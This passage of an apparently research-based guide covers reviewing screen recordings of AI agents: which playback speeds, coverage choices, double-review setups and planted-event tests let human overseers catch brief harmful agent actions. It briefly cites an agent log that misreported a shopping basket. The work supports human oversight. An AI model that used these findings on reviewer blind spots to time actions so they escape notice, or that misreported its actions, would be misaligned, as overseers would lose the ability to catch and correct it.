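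If the agent waited before its next action and the notice stayed up for 6 seconds, the estimated chance of noticing it at 4x would rise from 28% to 88%. Skipping idle time would remove that gain, because a notice on an unchanging page looks like idle time. Browserbase's sample code for its older player turns on an option to skip inactive periods. A reviewer who uses such an option should check what it does to pages that appear just before a wait.

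A recording may also contain more than one clue that the agent sent something. If a reviewer had three independent 28% chances to notice a clue, the probability of noticing at least one would be 63%. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer who is looking at the wrong part of the screen may miss all three clues.

A text log would help here, since it could record the click on the submit button however briefly the result was visible. But logs can also be wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first experiment, one participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket when the browser showed only two. An AI judge given the instructions and action logs for AgentHorizon tasks, but no screenshots, scored 58%, where guessing would give 50%.

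### Where the estimate is probably too high or too low

The curve is probably too high for events that nobody expects. It gives a detection rate of 88% for an exposure of 1.5 seconds and 95% for 5 seconds. When Wood and Simons showed people an unexpected object for those lengths of time, only 41% and 49% noticed it. In the experiments by Kreitz and colleagues, about 65% to 70% noticed a cross that was visible for 4 seconds. Those participants were counting something else, whereas a reviewer is looking for problems. But a reviewer who is following what the agent is doing also has a demanding main task.

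Judging whether an action was wrong is also harder than the curve allows for. The participants who reviewed Magentic-UI's answers caught 54% of the errors with minutes to spare, which is far below the assumed maximum of 95%. If 0.5 replaces 0.95 in the formula, with the time constant at 0.5 seconds, the estimates fall to these:

| Event | 1x | 2x | 4x | 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-second dialog | 46% | 33% | 15% | 0% |
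| 6-second event | 50% | 50% | 46% | 33% |

The ratio between speeds does not depend on the maximum. A reviewer at 4x finds about a third as many 1.5-second dialogs as at 1x, or just over a fifth as many if the time constant is 1.0. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing speeds than for predicting how many events a particular reviewer will find.

The curve leaves out the pace of events, so its estimates are probably too high for busy recordings at 2x and above. In the network-address experiment by Sawyer and colleagues, people detected 89% of matches when a new row appeared every 7.5 seconds and 66% when one appeared every 3.75 seconds, even though every row stayed on screen for more than three seconds. The curve predicts almost no difference between the two. An agent recording with one step every 5.8 seconds reaches the faster pace at about 1.5x. The experiment was small and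 its task required close comparison of numbers, so the drop may not be the same size for agent recordings. But if a reviewer has to check each step against an instruction, the curve's estimate of 95% detection for a 6-second event at 2x is hard to believe.

The curve is probably too low for distinctive pictures at very short exposures. It predicts that nobody will notice anything in 0.2 seconds, but doctors reading capsule recordings detected about a quarter of abnormalities in a mode that showed a typical five-image lesion for that long. A bank's login page or a large red warning might be as recognizable as a lesion. New windows also stand out more than lesions because the rest of the screen is usually still.

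The curve is also too low for actions that leave lasting traces. If an agent changes a document's sharing settings, the confirmation may disappear in 1.5 seconds, but a small icon may show the new setting for the next ten minutes, giving the reviewer many more chances to find out what happened. The fishing-boat results fit this pattern, since reviewers counted the fish that crews kept more accurately than the animals they discarded. Those reviewers also paused and went back to check, which the curve does not allow for. People who do the same with agent recordings should find more than the curve predicts, if something first catches their attention.

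The estimate also does not give a false alarm rate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants rarely rejected a correct answer, but they had time to check. At 8x, a reviewer who sees only half of a message may report many harmless actions, or may decide that nothing is clear enough to report. Either response would also change the hit rate, and a formula based only on exposure time cannot predict which will happen.

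## Choosing a speed when reviewing time is limited, and testing it

A reviewer with eight hours of agent recordings and two hours to watch them can see a quarter of the footage at 1x, half of it at 2x or all of it at 4x. Slower playback makes each event easier to notice, but 1x is often the worst choice because the reviewer misses everything in the footage they never play.

### Multiplying accuracy by coverage

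The share of events that the reviewer finds is the hit rate multiplied by the share of footage watched:

share found = hit rate × (speed × viewing time / length of footage)

The part in brackets cannot exceed 1. The table uses the hit rates assumed earlier for agent recordings, with a time constant of 0.5 seconds.

| Speed | Footage watched | 1.5-second events: hit rate | 1.5-second events: share found | 6-second events: hit rate | 6-second events: share found |
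|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 25% | 88% | 22% | 95% | 24% |
| 2x | 50% | 63% | 32% | 95% | 47% |
| 4x | 100% | 28% | 28% | 88% | 88% |
| 8x | 100% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 63% |

At 4x, the reviewer finds nearly four times as many of the 6-second events as at 1x. For the 1.5-second events, 2x is slightly better than 4x, and the best speed on this curve is about 2.5x, at which the reviewer finds 33%. Playing everything at 8x takes one hour, but a reviewer who used the second hour to watch it all again would find at most 87% of the 6-second events, no more than in one pass at 4x.

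If reviewers need twice as long to notice things (a time constant of 1.0 seconds), the shares for the brief events fall to 17%, 20% and 15% at 1x, 2x and 4x. For the longer events, they are 24%, 45%, 69% and 40% at 1x, 2x, 4x and 8x. The best speeds are still 2x for the brief events and 4x for the longer ones, so the choice of speed depends less on the assumed curve than the percentages do.

When some footage would otherwise go unwatched, speeding up playback helps reviewers detect more events as long as the hit rate falls by a smaller factor than the speed rises. Going from 1x to 2x doubles the footage covered in the same time, so it helps unless the hit rate drops by half or more.

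The calculation assumes that events are spread evenly through the footage and matter equally, and that the reviewer never pauses and stays equally alert for two hours. A reviewer who spends 20 of the 120 minutes pausing and replaying covers only 83% of the footage at 4x.

### When to leave footage unwatched

Watching all of the footage is worse than watching part of it if the reviewer has to play it too fast to recognize the events. Suppose a reviewer has time to watch all of the footage at 4x or half of it at 2x, and each message in the footage stays on screen for six seconds and takes three seconds to read. At 2x, each message is visible for three seconds, so the reviewer has just enough time to read the messages in the half they watch. At 4x, the reviewer sees every message, but only for 1.5 seconds, which is half the time needed to read it.

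Faster playback is also worse when the reviewer knows where the trouble is likely to be. For example, the reviewer might see from a command log that the agent made all its payments and deleted all its files within the same two hours. Watching only those hours at 1x would find more of the 1.5-second events than watching a random half of the footage at 2x if more than 36% of them occurred in those hours. For 6-second events, the two hours would have to contain more than 93% of them for the reviewer to find more than by watching all the footage at 4x.

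A reviewer who only needs to estimate how often an agent does something should also watch a random sample slowly. If the reviewer finds 11 events in two randomly chosen hours out of eight, at a hit rate of 88%, the full eight hours probably contain about 50. A low count at 4x is harder to interpret, because it could mean few events or many misses. The sample has to be random because reviewers who always watch the first two hours will never see mistakes that agents make only late in a long task.

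Checking false alarms also takes time. If a fast pass produces 30 doubtful reports and each takes a minute to check, the checking uses a quarter of the two hours.

### One pass at 1x or two at 2x

Two passes at 2x take as long as one at 1x. For lectures, the two methods gave equal test scores, but for detection, the answer depends on whether the second pass catches what the first one missed. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing an event both times is:

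m₁₂ = m₁ × m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates in the two passes. At 2x, the estimated miss rate for a 1.5-second dialog is 37%, so the reviewer would miss 13% of the dialogs in both passes and find the other 87%. A single pass at 1x finds about the same share, 88%. If the reviewer missed exactly the same dialogs both times, the total found would stay at 63% after the second pass.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, show how to measure where a task lies between these extremes. They assume that a viewer cannot find some share of the targets, d, on either pass, and misses others at random:

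d = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / (1 − m₁ − m₂ + m₁₂)

The denominator is the share of targets found both times. Suppose a reviewer watches footage with 100 planted targets twice, misses 37 in each pass, and misses 20 of them both times. Then d is 0.063/0.46, or 14%. About 14 of the targets are effectively impossible for that reviewer to find at that speed, so a third pass would not find them.

Li and colleagues had people look for a letter T among Ls on a plain background, showing each display twice, and d was not significantly different from zero. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder version and found more double misses than chance predicts. It placed each result on a scale from 0% (fully independent misses) to 100% (fully repeated misses), and the averages ranged from 11% to 30%. Two passes at 2x would find 82% of the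 1.5-second dialogs at 20% on that scale, and 80% at 30%. One pass at 1x would find more in both cases.

Repeated misses seem to come mainly from targets that are hard to see. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) showed 22 people displays with two Ts, each display twice. When both Ts stood out, people missed a T on both showings of 4.8% of displays. When one T was faint, the figure was 17.8%, and people usually missed the same T both times.

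Misses are probably more correlated between two viewings of a recording than they were in these experiments, where the letters stayed on the screen until people answered. A dialog too brief to read at 2x will be unreadable on both viewings. A player that skips frames may drop the same ones again, and a reviewer who thinks file deletions are harmless will ignore them both times.

Having a second person review the footage avoids some of these problems, but colleagues also tend to miss the same things. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that adding a second radiologist and a discussion raised the share of breast cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the two radiologists' misses had been independent, the share would have been 87%. Some of the cancers may not have been visible to anyone, and the same may be true of some events in a recording.

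Laboratory results are more encouraging. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, found that pairs of people missed substantially fewer rare targets in simulated mammograms than individuals did. Pairs who worked in the same room became better at telling targets from non-targets. Pairs in separate rooms missed fewer because they reported targets more readily, since a "yes" from either person was enough. Accepting every report from either of two passes also increases false alarms. If each pass has a false alarm rate of 5% and the errors are independent, the combined rate is nearly 10%.

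One pass at 1x is safer than two passes at 2x for brief events. For 6-second events, the hit rate is about 95% at 2x, and a second pass can only raise it. It is better for a different person to do the second pass, but there is little reason to have them watch the recordings in a different order, because changing the order made no difference in the experiments by Kunar and colleagues.

### Testing speeds with planted events

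All these calculations depend on hit rates that nobody has measured for agent recordings. A team that reviews many such recordings can measure its own hit rates by planting known events in them.

1. **Choose the event types that matter.** Two or three are enough, such as a 1.5-second confirmation dialog, a 6-second message that the reviewer has to read, and an email to the wrong person. Write down how long each one lasts and what a reviewer must report to get credit. "Something odd happened" should not count as finding the wrong recipient.

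2. **Plant them in realistic recordings.** The best method is to run an agent in a test environment and make it perform the action, because an image pasted into a finished video may look different from its surroundings. Airports have this problem with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample of these images, and 24% contained visible artifacts. Reviewers who learn to spot artifacts will score well without getting better at finding real events. Place the events at random times, and include some stretches with none.

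3. **Assign the speeds.** Different people should see each recording at each speed, and nobody should see the same recording twice. With three groups of reviewers and three recordings, the plan looks like this:

| | Recording A | Recording B | Recording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1x | 2x | 4x |
| Group 2 | 2x | 4x | 1x |
| Group 3 | 4x | 1x | 2x |

If everyone watches A, then B, then C, each speed comes first, second and third equally often, so practice and tiredness affect all three speeds about equally. An easy recording also can't favour one speed, as it could in the fishing-boat comparison.

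4. **Keep the locations secret.** Reviewers should not know when the planted events occur or how many there are, and neither should anyone who talks to them during the test. Everyone should get the same instructions about whether to report doubtful cases.

5. **Score hits and false alarms.** A press shortly after an event should still count, but the allowance has to be in viewing time. Two seconds of reaction time covers two seconds of the recording at 1x and eight at 4x. For false alarms, count the one-minute segments where the reviewer reported something that a check at 1x could not confirm.

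6. **Compare the speeds separately for each event type.** Then multiply each hit rate by the share of footage that the team could cover at that speed in its normal working time.

If each recording lasts two hours and contains 20 planted events, twelve reviewers would provide 240 viewings of planted events at each speed, and each would spend three and a half hours watching.

### How many events a test needs

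Small tests can easily miss large differences. For two hit rates p₁ and p₂, the number of event viewings needed at each speed is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% significance level and 80% power. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference.

| True hit rates | Event viewings needed at each speed |
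|---|---|
| 88% and 63% | 43 |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |

A modest test could confirm or refute the estimated difference between 1x and 2x for 1.5-second dialogs, shown in the first row. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 viewings per speed for each event type. If the 240 viewings in the example cover two types, each type gets only 120.

The formula assumes that viewings are independent, but the same reviewer's habits affect all of their viewings. Twenty people who each watch ten events therefore give a more trustworthy result than two people who each watch a hundred. The number of different events also matters, because a tester learns little about other dialogs from 200 viewings of the same one.

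A perfect score can also be misleading. If reviewers find all 30 planted events at 4x, the miss rate might still be close to 10%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of the relevant rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. When something has not happened in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 events.

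The rule works because a reviewer who misses 10% of events has a 0.9³⁰ chance, or about 4%, of finding 30 in a row. Finding all 30 therefore makes a miss rate much above 10% implausible, but does not rule out 5% or 8%. A stricter version, described on a University of York statistics page, uses a cutoff of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 11.6%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to find about 300 events without a miss.

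### Why a test full of planted events flatters reviewers

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first demonstrated it in a 2005 experiment, described by Kunar and colleagues, in which people looked for pictures of tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A test with an event planted every six minutes may therefore give a much higher hit rate than ordinary work, where a reviewer might watch for days without seeing anything wrong.

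Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory session.

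| | Normal work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The two settings differed in how rare cancers were, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

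The effect also appears when people watch continuously, as reviewers do. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), people watched 24 letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw the target letter. Each letter took about six seconds to cross. People found about 43% of targets when one appeared in 40% of the six-second periods, and 37% when one appeared in 10% of them. The drop was much smaller than in the other experiments, but the rare targets still appeared about once a minute, far more often than most harmful actions by agents.

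In a second experiment, people looked for a common letter and a rare one at the same time, and found the rare one less often. So if a test contains many confirmation dialogs and one deleted file, reviewers may be more likely to miss the deletion than they would be if deletions were as common as the dialogs. They may still find a larger share of the dialogs than they would in ordinary work.

Reviewers may miss extremely rare targets even more often than rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

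People seem to miss even dangerous events more often when those events are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second. Hazards appeared in either 50% or 4% of the clips. When drivers learned after each clip whether they were right, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter, whose miss rate at least doubled.

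People appear to miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity increased this reluctance by 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true increase may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. The increase was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every answer, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Reviewers of recordings rarely get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker than in many experiments.

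Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. If they are right, giving reviewers breaks will help more than telling them to report doubtful cases.

### Correcting for rarity

The most reliable correction is to plant a few events in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. This is too slow for comparing several speeds. With one event per two hours of footage, 200 events would require 400 hours of footage, which would take 200 hours to view at 2x. It makes more sense to compare speeds in a short test with many events, choose a speed, and then measure the hit rate at that speed with perhaps 50 events planted over several months. If reviewers find 70% of the 50, the true rate is probably between about 57% and 83%.

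Until those results arrive, the team can use signal detection theory to roughly adjust the hit rate from the short test. Suppose reviewers in that test have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which makes their sensitivity (d′) 2.12, but in ordinary work they report something in only 2% of segments where nothing happened. If their sensitivity is the same, their hit rate in ordinary work is 53%. The team can measure the false alarm rate in ordinary work without planting anything, by checking reviewers' routine reports at 1x.

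This adjustment is probably too small. It predicts from the laboratory results of Evans and colleagues that the radiologists would miss 17% of cancers in their normal work, but they missed 30%. The adjusted hit rate is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

Planting events can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a rare letter. Some students also got 50 extra displays containing the letter, scattered among 250 ordinary ones, and learned where the letter was after each extra display. They found more of the rare letters in the ordinary displays than the other students did, with almost no false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra displays contained it.

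A team could use this by regularly planting events like the ones it fears most. But the hit rate it measured would then apply only to those events, and only while the planting continued. A reviewer who has seen 30 planted payment dialogs this month will be alert to payment dialogs but may be no better at noticing a changed password.

### Signs that a speed is too high

The clearest sign that a speed is too high is that reviewers find fewer planted events per hour of viewing than they did at the next slower speed. In the two-hour example, this happens with the 1.5-second events when the speed rises from 2x to 4x. A gap between event types is an earlier warning. If reviewers still find nearly all the 6-second events but only half of the brief ones, the speed is too high for brief events, even if the overall hit rate looks acceptable.

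Two people can also test a speed on ordinary recordings by separately reviewing the same footage at that speed and comparing their confirmed finds. If one finds 20 events and the other finds 9 of those 20, the second reviewer's hit rate is about 45%. The true figure is lower if both tend to miss the same events. Random spot checks at 1x also help.

A sharp rise in false alarms suggests that reviewers are guessing from glimpses. If hits and false alarms both fall, the team should ask reviewers to report sightings they are unsure about before it lowers the speed.

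A supervisor can also stop the video at random and ask the reviewer what the agent just did and why. A reviewer who can name the website but not the action is following only the gist. This test is more informative than asking whether the speed feels comfortable, because the lecture viewers sometimes misjudged what they had lost.

Finally, the team should calculate the effective speed by dividing the length of the footage by the time the review took. If a reviewer takes three hours, including pauses, to get through eight hours of footage at a nominal 4x, the effective speed is 2.7x. Some pauses are useful, but if the reviewer spends most of that time rereading messages that passed too quickly, they might do just as well at a steady 2.5x, with less risk of missing messages without noticing.
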